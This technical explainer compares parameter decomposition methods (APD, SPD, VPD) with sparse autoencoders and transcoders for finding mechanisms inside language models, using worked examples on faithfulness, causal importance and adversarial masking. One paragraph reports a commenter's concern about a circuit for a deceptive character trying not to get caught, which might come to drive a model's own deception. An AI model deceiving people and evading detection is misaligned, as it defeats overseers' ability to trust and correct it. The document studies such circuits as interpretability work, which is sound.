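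Something similar may happen in real dictionaries. Braun and colleagues discuss a latent for Einstein whose direction resembles those of latents related to physics, to Germany and to famous people. They believe it points partly towards physics because the network applies its physics mechanisms to activations along that direction, though they do not test this. If they are right, and the same is true of Germany and famous people, the Einstein latent counts as one active feature, but the network uses at least three mechanisms.

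### Parts in constant use

Some signals matter at nearly every position in a text. Bushnaq and colleagues found a clear example in an attention layer of their language model. The layer computes a query and a key at each position. The dot product between one position's query and an earlier position's key helps determine how much information moves from the earlier position to the later one.

VPD predicts how much of each subcomponent must be kept to preserve the output, on a scale from 0 to 1. This number is the subcomponent's causal importance. In the query matrix, subcomponent 1.attn.q:316 is causally important at 96.7 percent of positions, and its partner in the key matrix, 1.attn.k:329, at 99.8 percent.

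Two subcomponents that matter at every position together direct attention to recent tokens. Their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. When the researchers ablated the pair's query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Ablating other query subcomponents made no distinguishable difference. About 19 subcomponents matter at an average position across this attention layer and the block of neurons that follows it, so the pair makes up roughly a tenth of that count.

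The same query subcomponent is in constant use, but it supports an occasional behaviour as well as a constant one. In the occasional behaviour, it interacts with 1.attn.k:119, a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words. This key subcomponent matters at only 16 percent of positions, and the pair appears to draw attention back to earlier boundaries in the text.

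Sparse autoencoders produce dense parts too. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens, mainly in the language model Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these latents were artifacts of the autoencoder's training, they removed the subspace spanned by the latents from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, dense ones appeared again. This is good evidence that the dense signals are in the model's activations.

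Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. According to Dorrell's analysis, this is because latents cannot be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions needs one latent for each. Dorrell proved that, for a one-dimensional signal and a small sparsity penalty, two opposite latents are enough, and one is enough if the signal is active less than half the time. One rank-one subcomponent can handle both directions because the dot product $v \cdot x$ can have either sign. A permanent signal could therefore appear as two latents that are each active about half the time, or as one subcomponent that is always active. Either way, it adds about one to the number of active components at each position.

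Position in a text is a plausible example. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes two latents that were always the densest in autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small. One grew stronger later in the text and was active about 40 percent of the time, while the other grew stronger towards the beginning and was active about 35 percent of the time. The paper conjectures that opposite latents are generally caused by failed optimisation, but Dorrell's result shows that even a perfectly optimised dictionary would contain them.

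Other dense latents may still be artefacts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a family of latents that activate on more than 90 percent of tokens and seem unrelated to any meaning. Dorrell's solution for a one-dimensional signal has no latents this dense, so the reported latents may result from how a particular autoencoder was built or trained.

A dense latent can reflect a real signal without corresponding to a mechanism, since the network might not use the signal. Sun and colleagues tested this for a group of latents whose directions have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing some of these directions changed the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The effect shrank when the researchers froze a normalisation step through which they suspected it worked. These results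 suggest that the model has a permanent mechanism for regulating confidence. However, removing other directions in the group had a negligible effect, and Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of all the dense latents.

Some dense latents have no obvious fixed meaning. One pair of opposite latents seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions and asked another language model to judge the results. The continuations usually matched the latents' meaning in that text, but the match was often unclear when they were compared with examples from other texts. These directions might be registers that track the current topic. If so, a single mechanism could read and write a register whose contents have little in common from one text to the next.

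### Are transformers sparse enough?

Parameter decomposition can handle a few permanent subcomponents, but it would struggle if most important mechanisms were permanent. A commenter on the VPD announcement worried that the method seems to rely on components that affect only a small share of tokens, while the circuits most worth understanding may be useful on many. The commenter's example was a circuit for a deceptive character trying not to get caught. It might matter on one token in 10,000 during pretraining, but much more often after later training if it had come to drive the model's own deception. The commenter added that transformers do not seem very sparse, although small ones might still have sparse explanations because the world they model probably does.

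One of the VPD researchers replied that the method can find components that matter on many tokens, and gave the recent-token pair as an example. The researcher conceded that it would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if every position used all of them. If the circuits are sometimes idle, separating them should lower the training loss, but the researcher did not know whether the method could do this in practice for two circuits that are both used often.

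The incentive to separate circuits fades as they come to run at nearly every position. Suppose two rank-one circuits in the same matrix each run independently at a fraction $q$ of positions. If the decomposition has one piece per circuit, a position needs $2q$ pieces on average. If each piece is a mixture of the two circuits, a position needs both pieces whenever either circuit runs, so the average is $2q(2 - q)$.

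| How often each circuit runs | Separate pieces needed | Mixed pieces needed | Saving from separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 47% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |

When both circuits always run, the saving is zero, and counting active components cannot distinguish the right pair of pieces from infinitely many mixtures of them. Sun and colleagues describe the same difficulty for dictionaries, where dense latents may span the right subspace without matching the directions the model uses. They suggest parameter decomposition as one way to find features that are not sparse, but the count would not resolve this ambiguity.

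The sparsity measured with VPD doesn't settle the question either. With all its subcomponents, the decomposed model had a prediction loss of 2.72, close to the original model's 2.71. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents with a causal importance above zero, about 2 percent of the live ones at an average position, the loss rose to 2.94. Small contributions from many of the removed subcomponents could explain part of that increase.

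It may therefore be better to treat use as a matter of degree. Bushnaq and colleagues leave room for this, since they need to assume only that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms "by the same amount" on every input. Suppose two circuits run at every position. At half the positions, ablating the first would change the output by 1 and ablating the second would change it by 0.01. At the other half, the effects are reversed. If use is all-or-nothing, both circuits are always active, so pieces that mix the circuits do as well as pieces that separate them. If we ignore changes below 0.05, each position needs only one of the separate pieces but both of the mixed ones, because each mixed piece contains part of the circuit that matters there. So we can tell the circuits apart by tolerating small errors, even though both always run.

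Causal importance can already take intermediate values, but Bushnaq and colleagues say that in practice it mostly separates subcomponents into important and unimportant ones. They propose predicting how accurate a description must be before a given subcomponent is worth including. The same decomposition could then provide a short, rough account of a computation or a longer, more exact one. Their measurements suggest that the least important subcomponents add little. When they dropped all subcomponents with an importance of 0.1 or less, instead of only those at zero, the loss rose only from 2.94 to 2.95.

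If mechanisms were graded by importance, the number counted as active would depend on how much error a researcher accepts, so a fair comparison between two decompositions would have to hold the error constant. Grading also helps only when the importance of mechanisms varies from input to input. If a transformer used most of its mechanisms on every input and in the same proportions, any cut-off would select the same mechanisms each time.

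## Requiring components to sum to the network's weights

Parameter decomposition requires the components to add up to the network's own weights, a requirement called parameter faithfulness. Without it, four rank-one pieces could reproduce the linear layer discussed above on every input and still add up to twice its weights. Parameter faithfulness is the clearest difference between parameter decomposition and dictionary training, since the latents of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder don't have to add up to anything in the network.

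### The faithfulness loss and the leftover

APD doesn't impose the requirement exactly. Braun and colleagues penalise the mean squared error between the network's parameter vector and the sum of the components:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\theta_i - \sum_c P_{c,i}\Big)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. Take the two-by-two matrix from the start, which flattens to (2, −2, 2, 0). Suppose training has found one piece exactly, (2, −2, 1, −1), but has the other at only 80 percent of its strength, (0, 0, 0.8, 0.8). The sum is (2, −2, 1.8, −0.2). Two of the four entries are off by 0.2, so the loss is 0.02.

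The faithfulness loss compares the sum of the components with the network's weights, so it does not depend on any input. A dictionary's reconstruction error, by contrast, depends on the activations in its training sample. If some weights matter only for a rare kind of text, they must still end up in some component even if the sample contains no such text, although nothing then determines which component gets them.

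Each APD component has as many entries as the whole network, so a hundred components take up a hundred times the network's memory. For SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads from the direction $V_c$ and writes to the direction $U_c$, and the loss is again the mean squared error over all the weights. The largest matrices in the language model that VPD decomposed are 3,072 by 768. Each has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one subcomponent takes only 3,840 numbers to store. The subcomponents can add up to the matrix exactly if there are at least as many of them as its rank.

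In practice the error can be tiny. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to a two-layer transformer that had learned to copy the token following an earlier occurrence of a marker. They report a faithfulness loss of $3 \times 10^{-9}$, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.00005 per weight.

The size of the error doesn't reveal its effect, however. In the two-by-two example, the missing fifth of the second piece makes no difference on the input (1, −1), but on (1, 1) the output is (0, 1.6) instead of (0, 2). VPD therefore treats the leftover as a component in its own right, the Δ-component. For each weight matrix $W^l$ it is

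$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c U^l_c (V^l_c)^\top.$$

With Δ included, the sum is exact by definition, so the important question is whether Δ contains anything the network uses. Bushnaq and colleagues fix Δ's causal importance at zero, so training ablates it by varying amounts and penalises any change in the output. They also penalise its mean squared size, using the same formula as SPD's faithfulness loss. They want both safeguards because Δ can have a rank above one, so it could hide a more complicated computation than any single subcomponent can, and because training doesn't test every possible ablation.

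Deleting Δ while keeping every subcomponent at full strength raises prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.72, as mentioned earlier. The original model reached 2.72 after about 82 percent of its training compute, so Δ holds something the model uses. The decomposition also omits the table that converts tokens into vectors and back. Together, the subcomponents and Δ cover about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters.

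### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon network of Elhage and colleagues shows what a faithful split can look like. It computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where $W$ squeezes five features into two numbers and its transpose reads them out again. If the five directions have length 1, the matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 \\ 0 & 0.95 & 0.59 & -0.59 & -0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

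Now make one piece per column, with zeros everywhere else. The piece for feature 2, for example, is

$$Z^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.31 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.95 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.31 \\ 0.95 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each piece has rank one. Every column of $W$ appears in exactly one piece, so the five pieces add up to $W$ and the faithfulness loss is zero.

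Suppose only feature 2 is present, with strength 1. The whole matrix turns the input into (0.31, 0.95), and so does $Z^{(2)}$ alone, because the other pieces multiply zeros. The transpose then produces the readings (0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81). If every bias is −0.31, the output is (0, 0.69, 0, 0, 0). Using only $Z^{(2)}$ in both steps gives the readings (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the same output. The other four pieces contributed only interference, which the biases and the ReLU removed. Braun and colleagues therefore take the five columns as the network's true mechanisms, which a good method should find.

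The match fails when interference gets through. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, the readings are (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5), and the network wrongly outputs 0.31 for feature 2 and zero for every other feature. With only the pieces for features 1 and 3, it would output zero for every feature. Reproducing the network's error also requires the piece for feature 2, although feature 2 is absent. Braun and colleagues found this small network difficult to decompose with APD and suspect that interference was the cause.

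Singular value decomposition, the standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, can't find the five columns. It requires the directions that the pieces write to be perpendicular, and a plane has room for only two. For the pentagon, one valid result is to split $W$ by row:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.95 & 0.59 & -0.59 & -0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

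This split is just as faithful and has fewer pieces in total, but every feature except feature 1 needs all of them. An input with a single feature needs 1.8 pieces on average, compared with one under the split by column. Rotating the axes gives other valid splits, but none with a lower average, because no two of the five directions are perpendicular.

The five pieces are perpendicular in parameter space, even though the five directions lie in a plane and can't all be perpendicular to one another. A two-by-five matrix has ten entries, so its parameter space has ten dimensions, and no two of the flattened pieces share a nonzero entry.

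Each mechanism in this network also includes a bias. If we removed the first bias while only feature 2 was present, and left $W$ intact, the network would output 0.31 for feature 1. Like APD, SPD does not decompose the biases and keeps them always switched on. Both papers note that one could instead append the biases to the weight matrix as an extra column, which multiplies a constant input of 1, and decompose them with the other weights.

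### Why dictionaries can keep growing

When Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents for the pentagon matrix, five of them matched the columns and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. They then inserted between the network's two steps a two-by-two identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged. SPD split the identity matrix into two subcomponents and again left the rest unused. A transcoder could use five latents for this matrix, one for each corner of the pentagon, for the same reason it could keep splitting the linear layer discussed earlier.

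Five weakened pieces of the identity matrix could also add up to it, but every single-feature input would then need all five. The sum requirement therefore prevents the splitting only when combined with the count of active pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe parameter components as "just a different set of coordinates" for the network's weights. Any subset of the components sums to weights that the original architecture could have had. A dictionary is a separate network, usually much wider than the original layer and often with a different nonlinearity, so it can represent functions that the layer could not. Choosing its architecture therefore involves guessing what form the network's computations take.

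A transcoder leaves an error if its latents use a different nonlinearity from the network's. The neurons of the model that VPD decomposed use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A finite sum of ReLU latents is piecewise linear, so it can approximate a smooth curve but never match it exactly. Braun and colleagues note more generally that a transcoder with finitely many latents always leaves some error. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem because it leaves the network's nonlinearities in place.

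A dictionary's error is a different vector for every input, whereas Δ is one fixed matrix for each weight matrix. But parameter decomposition is exact only when all its components and Δ are included. Keeping only the components that seem important for an input introduces an error, which in VPD's language model was much larger than the error from deleting Δ.

### Same behaviour, different weights

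Researchers who look for circuits in networks often call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the network's output on some task. Braun and colleagues distinguish this behavioural faithfulness from faithfulness to the parameters. Components that add up to the network's weights must behave like the network when all of them are switched on. The reverse doesn't hold, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, these two networks give the same output for every $x$:

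$$y = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x), \qquad y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x).$$

Components that add up to the weights of the second network would be behaviourally faithful to the first, but their faithfulness loss would be 1.

The difference is harmless here, since the two networks do the same thing on different scales. But two networks can also reach the same answers by different methods, as two programs can sort a list in different ways. A decomposition of one would then explain the other poorly. Requiring the components to sum to the network's weights excludes both kinds of substitute. This is stricter than necessary, but researchers have the weights anyway, so little is lost by using them.

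Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, nevertheless drop the requirement. Their method trains rank-one pieces to reproduce the output of a weight matrix on the activations it receives, by minimising the average of

$$\Big\lVert W x - \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c \Big\rVert^2.$$

The gate $g_c$ is 1 if piece $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. They also tried VPD's losses on the weights and on ablations, but left those losses out because their effects were mixed or negative. The resulting objective would give a perfect score to the four pieces that add up to $2W$, as long as only the matching piece is active on each input. The pieces it finds may still be useful and easy to interpret, but they need not add up to the network's weights.

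Cao and colleagues also count transcoders as a special case of parameter decomposition. This fits their definition because a latent $\mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot x)$ equals $v \cdot x$ times a gate that opens when the product is positive. Without the sum requirement, little distinguishes the two families of methods.

### What the sum leaves open

The requirement alone doesn't determine a decomposition, because infinitely many sets of vectors have the same sum. Limiting the pieces to rank one doesn't change this. For the pentagon matrix, let $V$ be any invertible five-by-five matrix and set $U = WV^{-1}$. Then $W = UV$ is a sum of five rank-one pieces, each the product of a column of $U$ and the matching row of $V$. The split by column is the case where $V$ is the identity matrix.

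Another choice of $V$ mixes features 1 and 2 and leaves the other three pieces alone. One mixed piece reads $f_1 + f_2$ and writes to (0.65, 0.48), and the other reads $f_1 - f_2$ and writes to (0.35, −0.48). When only feature 1 is present, they write (0.65, 0.48) and (0.35, −0.48), which add up to the correct (1, 0). When only feature 2 is present, their sum is again correct. The faithfulness loss is zero for both this split and the split by column, but the mixed split needs two pieces for a single feature.

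Components unrelated to the network's computation, such as a lookup table of the training data, can still meet this requirement if one more component makes up the difference between their sum and the weights. Something similar can happen by accident when the data are narrow. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. They warn that when a decomposition covers so little of a model, training can write new computations into components that would otherwise be unused. The result may be a circuit that gives the right answers but is smaller than the model's own, while components not used for either sentence make up the difference in the weights. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of the layers with their decomposed versions at each step, so that an invented circuit could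 not work only when all of its parts were present.

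## Deciding which components an input uses

Many different sets of components add up to the same weights, so training also has to favour sets in which each input needs only a few. This requires identifying which components an input needs. One could remove every combination of components and check how the output changes, but a hundred components have $2^{100}$ combinations, and each takes a separate run of the network. APD, SPD and VPD use tests that need less compute, and each successive method sets a stricter standard for calling a component unused.

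### Gradient attributions and a fixed quota

APD begins each training step by estimating how much every component matters for the output, a number called its attribution. Braun and colleagues calculate it from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each parameter changes. For a network with one output $f$, the size of the attribution is

$$A_c(x) = \left|\nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot P_c\right|.$$

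This is how much the output would change if we gradually removed component $c$ and the output kept changing at its initial rate throughout. A network with several outputs needs a separate gradient calculation for each.

APD then keeps only the components with the largest attributions, adds them up to get a new parameter vector $\kappa(x)$, and runs the network again with these parameters. The minimality loss measures the difference $D$ between the two outputs:

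$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f_{\theta}(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big).$$

Reducing this loss makes the selected components better at reproducing the output without the others, which should raise their attributions on similar inputs. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the components so that the second run matched some of the network's hidden activations, because the selected components could otherwise reach the right output by a different computation.

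In a transcoder, a threshold keeps interference from activating latents that don't belong to the input. Braun and colleagues point out that attributions serve this purpose in APD. For example, when only feature 2 is present in the pentagon network, the reading of feature 4 is −0.81. The ReLU sets this to zero, so small changes to feature 4's component don't affect the output, and its attribution is zero.

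The number of components to keep, $k$, is hard to choose. Researchers usually don't know how many mechanisms a network uses, and the number can vary between inputs. APD therefore sets a quota for a whole batch of inputs. With an average quota of two per input and a batch of 100 inputs, it keeps the 200 largest attributions, regardless of which inputs they come from. But if the batch needs only 150 components, APD still activates 200, which can lead it to spread one computation over several components. Braun and colleagues believe this explains much of the "shrinkage" they saw in one toy network, where the learned components were weaker than the computations they represented. A quota that is too small would favour components that bundle several computations together. APD found the correct components only for a narrow range of settings.

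Gradients can also badly misestimate the effect of removing a component. Suppose a model scores two tokens, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. One component produces the winning token's entire 10-point lead, which gives that token a probability of 0.99995. The softmax is almost flat at this point, so the gradient predicts that removing the component would lower the probability by about 0.0005. The probability would actually fall to 0.5. The attribution is about 1,100 times too small, so APD could discard the one component that the prediction depends on. Braun and colleagues describe this kind of saturation as a known weakness of gradient attributions.

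Inhibition causes a similar error. If one component contributes 2 to a neuron and another contributes −3, the neuron's ReLU outputs zero. Small changes to either contribution leave the output at zero, so both attributions are zero. Yet removing the inhibiting component would raise the output to 2.

### Causal importance

SPD replaces both the gradient estimate and the quota with causal importance, the number from 0 to 1 for how much of a subcomponent an input needs. Bushnaq and colleagues write it as $g$ and use it to set the range of a mask $m$ that multiplies the subcomponent:

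$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

If $g$ is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If $g$ is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, depending on $r$. A causal importance of 0.4 allows masks from 0.4 to 1. Each subcomponent has its own $g$ and its own $r$, and the masked weight matrix is

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top.$$

The causal importances are right if the network gives nearly the same output for every permitted choice of masks. Since there are infinitely many choices, SPD draws each $r$ uniformly at random and penalises any difference between the masked network's output and the original. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one draw per training step was enough. Because masking everything at once makes the loss noisy, they added a second version that masks one layer at a time, which takes a separate forward pass for each matrix. VPD masks a random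 selection of the matrices instead, which gives much of the same variety in a single forward pass.

Measuring $g$ directly would also take too many runs, so both methods train networks to predict it. In SPD, each subcomponent has its own very small network, which receives only the dot product of the layer's input with the direction the subcomponent reads from. This was enough for toy networks, but whether a subcomponent matters can depend on what happens elsewhere in the network. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a single transformer that takes in the activations entering all the decomposed matrices and predicts all the causal importances at once. Unlike the language model, it can also use later tokens in the text. From the dimensions they give, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose.

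A predictor this large could perform some of the model's computation itself if its predictions were used directly as masks, because it could fine-tune the strength of every subcomponent at every position. Bushnaq and colleagues say that training on such masks easily gives almost perfect reconstruction, but that this wouldn't show that the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation. Choosing $r$ separately makes this fine-tuning much harder, because the predictor then controls only the lower end of each mask's range.

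Reconstruction alone gives the predictor no reason to call anything unimportant. It could set every $g$ to 1, which would leave all subcomponents intact on every input. SPD therefore adds an importance-minimality loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance-minimality}} = \sum_c |g_c|^p,$$

with $p$ greater than zero. The sum runs over the subcomponents of all the matrices. If every causal importance is either 0 or 1, this is simply the number of subcomponents that the input needs.

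### One pass with three subcomponents

Consider a layer with three neurons and three subcomponents, each of which writes to a different neuron. On some input the subcomponents contribute 2, 0.3 and −1. The ReLU blocks the negative number, so the layer's output is (2, 0.3, 0). Suppose the predictor has guessed causal importances of 0.9, 0.4 and 0:

| Contribution | $g$ | Random $r$ | Mask $m$ | Masked contribution | Output |
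|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

The squared error is $0.1^2 + 0.135^2$, or about 0.028. With $p = 1$, the causal importances add up to 1.3. If the penalty has a coefficient of 0.1, it adds 0.13 to the loss. The subcomponent that contributes −1 adds nothing to the loss, because no mask between 0 and 1 can change the output of its neuron.

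Over many draws of $r$, a subcomponent that contributes $a$ to a neuron's output causes an average squared error of $a^2(1-g)^2/3$. Adding the penalty gives

$$\frac{a^2(1-g)^2}{3} + 0.1\,g.$$

The best value of $g$ is $1 - 0.15/a^2$, or zero if that is negative. This gives 0.96 for the contribution of 2 and zero for the contribution of 0.3. Training would therefore raise the first value slightly from 0.9 and lower the second from 0.4 to zero, which leaves a small error but shortens the list. With a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the best value for the contribution of 0.3 would be 0.83, and the subcomponent would count as used.

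SPD thus replaces APD's quota with a penalty on the subcomponents each input uses. Some inputs can use many subcomponents and others few, but someone still has to choose the penalty's coefficient. The VPD paper lists this coefficient among the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active together. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues used 0.0002. At that value, ignoring a further penalty on how often each subcomponent is important, keeping one more subcomponent at every position lowers the total loss only if it reduces VPD's average reconstruction loss by more than 0.0002.

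### Why splitting a needed subcomponent doesn't pay

Suppose a dictionary method penalised the squares of its latents. A latent of strength 1 would add 1 to the penalty, but two identical latents of strength 0.5 would give the same reconstruction and add only 0.25 each. The method could keep lowering its penalty by making more copies. Dictionary methods that penalise the $p$-th power of their latents therefore restrict $p$ to 1 or less.

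With causal importance, however, cutting the subcomponent that contributes 2 in half raises the penalty from about 1 to about 2 for any value of $p$. Each half contributes 1, and removing either would change the output from 2 to 1, so both need a causal importance close to 1. Lowering both to 0.5 wouldn't help, because the masks could then fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and the output would average 1.5 instead of 2.

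SPD sometimes split subcomponents when the penalty was too strong. While developing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found that most of this splitting came from an implementation detail that allowed masks to fall slightly below zero. The splitting largely disappeared when they prevented this.

Since large values of $p$ don't reward splitting, VPD can start training with $p = 2$, which is easier to optimise. It then lowers $p$ steadily to 0.4, which brings the penalty closer to counting the components used. A causal importance of 1 always adds 1 to the penalty, but a causal importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 at the start and 0.40 at the end. This is probably part of why most of VPD's predictions end up near 0 or 1.

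### From random to worst-case masks

Random masks test only the average case, but the definition of causal importance covers every permitted mask. Suppose the output changes only if 20 particular masks each fall in a certain half of their range. About one random draw in a million meets this condition, so the failure hardly affects the average loss. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model's decomposition without an adversary, they could find masks that affected only supposedly unimportant parts yet made the output worse than random.

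VPD therefore adds an adversarial reconstruction loss, for which an optimiser searches for the values of $r$ that do the most damage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial-recon}} = \max_{r}\; D\big(f(x \mid W),\, f(x \mid W'(r))\big).$$

The search uses projected gradient ascent. It repeatedly moves every $r$ in the direction that increases the difference between the outputs, and resets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. It also covers the mask on the Δ-component.

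VPD gives the random and adversarial losses equal weight. The random masks keep training from stalling early on and from reducing ordinary performance to protect against rare failures.

### Why every combination matters

If an input doesn't need some of the subcomponents, SPD and VPD require the output to stay the same when any selection of them is removed, fully or partly. One could object that this is too strict, and that it might be enough for the output to stay the same when all of them are removed together.

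The stricter rule can give a different result when two components cancel each other. Suppose that, on some input, component A adds 3 to the output and component B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all unimportant components together could classify both as unimportant. But removing A alone lowers the output by 3, and removing B alone raises it by 3, so both are important under the stricter rule. Even random masks would reveal the problem, because the average squared error would be 1.5 if both had a causal importance of zero. The worst masks, which keep one component and remove the other, would give a squared error of 9.

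Calling both components unimportant would give a shorter description of this one input, but it would hide that the network performs two computations whose effects happen to cancel. It would also mislead someone who wanted to remove A to change the model's behaviour elsewhere. They would expect the output on this input to stay the same, but removing A alone would change it.

The looser rule also allows decompositions that have nothing to do with how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that is a lookup table. It has a component for each datapoint, which produces the network's output on that datapoint and is labeled important only there. One more component, labeled unimportant everywhere, makes the sum of all the components equal the network's weights. Each datapoint needs only one component and the reconstruction is perfect, but the table can be built without looking inside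 the network and would be useless for new inputs.

The simplest case is a network with a single weight, $y = 2x$, and a thousand training inputs. A sensible decomposition has the weight 2 as its only component. Another decomposition gives each input its own component with the value 2, and adds a component of −1,998 so that the total is still 2. On any input, the matching component alone gives the right answer. Both decompositions sum to the original weight and use only one component on each input, so they can't be distinguished by the sum or the count.

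The stricter rule excludes both the table and the four pieces that add up to $2W$, because keeping supposedly unimportant components must not change the output. In the table, keeping one extra component raises the weight to 4 and doubles the output, and keeping all thousand raises the weight to 2,000.

### Combining explanations of single inputs

The stricter rule also lets researchers combine what they learn about different inputs. Suppose the set of components $S_1$ explains the output on input $x_1$, and $S_2$ explains the output on $x_2$. A network that contains both sets should work on both inputs:

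$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} P_i\Big) \approx f(x_1 \mid \theta), \qquad f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} P_i\Big) \approx f(x_2 \mid \theta).$$

On $x_1$, the components in $S_2$ but not $S_1$ are unimportant. The rule covers keeping these components and removing the other unimportant ones, so the output should stay nearly the same. The same argument applies to $x_2$, with $S_1$ and $S_2$ swapped.

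If a model needs components A, B and C to close a bracket in one text, and B and D to choose a pronoun in another, we can study A, B, C and D as a small network that handles both texts. Adding more examples would produce an account of bracket closing in general, then of a wider range of behaviour, and eventually of the whole model. This approach would fail at the first step with the lookup table, because the components for two inputs already interfere with each other.

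How well this works in practice depends on how closely a decomposition meets the rule. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition of a language model is robust enough, because it withstands short adversarial searches but not long ones.

### When the adversary has too much freedom

Taken literally, however, the rule would reject decompositions that most researchers would want to accept. In a network with many circuits in superposition, the interference from inactive circuits mostly cancels because its signs are random, but an adversary with full control over the masks can keep the positive contributions and remove the negative ones.

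Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, with random signs, while the active circuits add 1. With all the circuits in place, the interference has a typical size of 0.32. The adversary can raise it to about 5, five times the signal, by keeping only the positive contributions. With 2,000 inactive circuits, the typical interference would rise to only 0.45, but the adversary could raise it to about 10. The gap between the worst case and normal operation therefore grows with the number of circuits in superposition. To protect the output, the predictor would have to mark hundreds of inactive circuits as important on every input, even if the decomposition had found each circuit exactly.

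Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalise systematic faults, in which one choice of masks changes the output on many inputs where it shouldn't, but not masks that exploit the noise on one particular input. They reason that someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove subcomponents that matter only in biological contexts. This choice is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated input, and even if it did, the edit would disrupt the model's output on that input and few others. But if the decomposition had a systematic fault, the same edit could change the model's behaviour on many subjects.

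They fix this by making the adversary use the same $r$ for a subcomponent on every element of a batch. In the example above, suppose the signs of the interference are unrelated from one input to the next. Masks that keep all the positive contributions on one input then keep a random mixture on another. Across 128 inputs, a single set of masks can push the output up by an average of at most about 0.35 per input, instead of 5. That is close to the noise that the network already tolerates. This does not protect the lookup table, because keeping all of its invented components would produce wrong outputs on almost every input.

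Ideally, the adversary would have to use one set of masks for the entire dataset, but training would then take too much compute. VPD's training instead gives every slot in the batch and every position in the text its own values of $r$. These values carry over to the next batch, where the same slot holds a different text, and the adversary updates them only three times per batch, so it has little opportunity to tune them to any one text. However, the values could get stuck where they do little damage, which would make the loss look better than it should. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start a new search on each batch, take more steps and share the values across the batch.

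### How much robustness to ask for

Sharing masks weakens the adversary but doesn't determine how strong it should be. The result still depends on the batch size and the number of search steps. If too little robustness is required, explanations of single inputs no longer combine, while requiring too much excludes short descriptions that are good enough for almost any purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much to require.

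They suggest starting from the ablations researchers might realistically perform and the inputs they care about. A decomposition would be robust enough if those ablations were unlikely to cause unexpected changes. They concede that the inactive circuits in the example play some part in the computation. A description that omits these circuits is therefore mostly rather than completely faithful, but it is much shorter and fails only for rare combinations of masks and inputs.

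This standard works best when researchers know which ablations they have in mind, as with a planned edit. For combining explanations, the relevant ablations are those that keep the components needed on other inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues propose focusing the adversary's search on similar combinations of subcomponents that matter on other datapoints in the same batch. They suggest this to make the search more effective, but it would also test more directly whether explanations combine.

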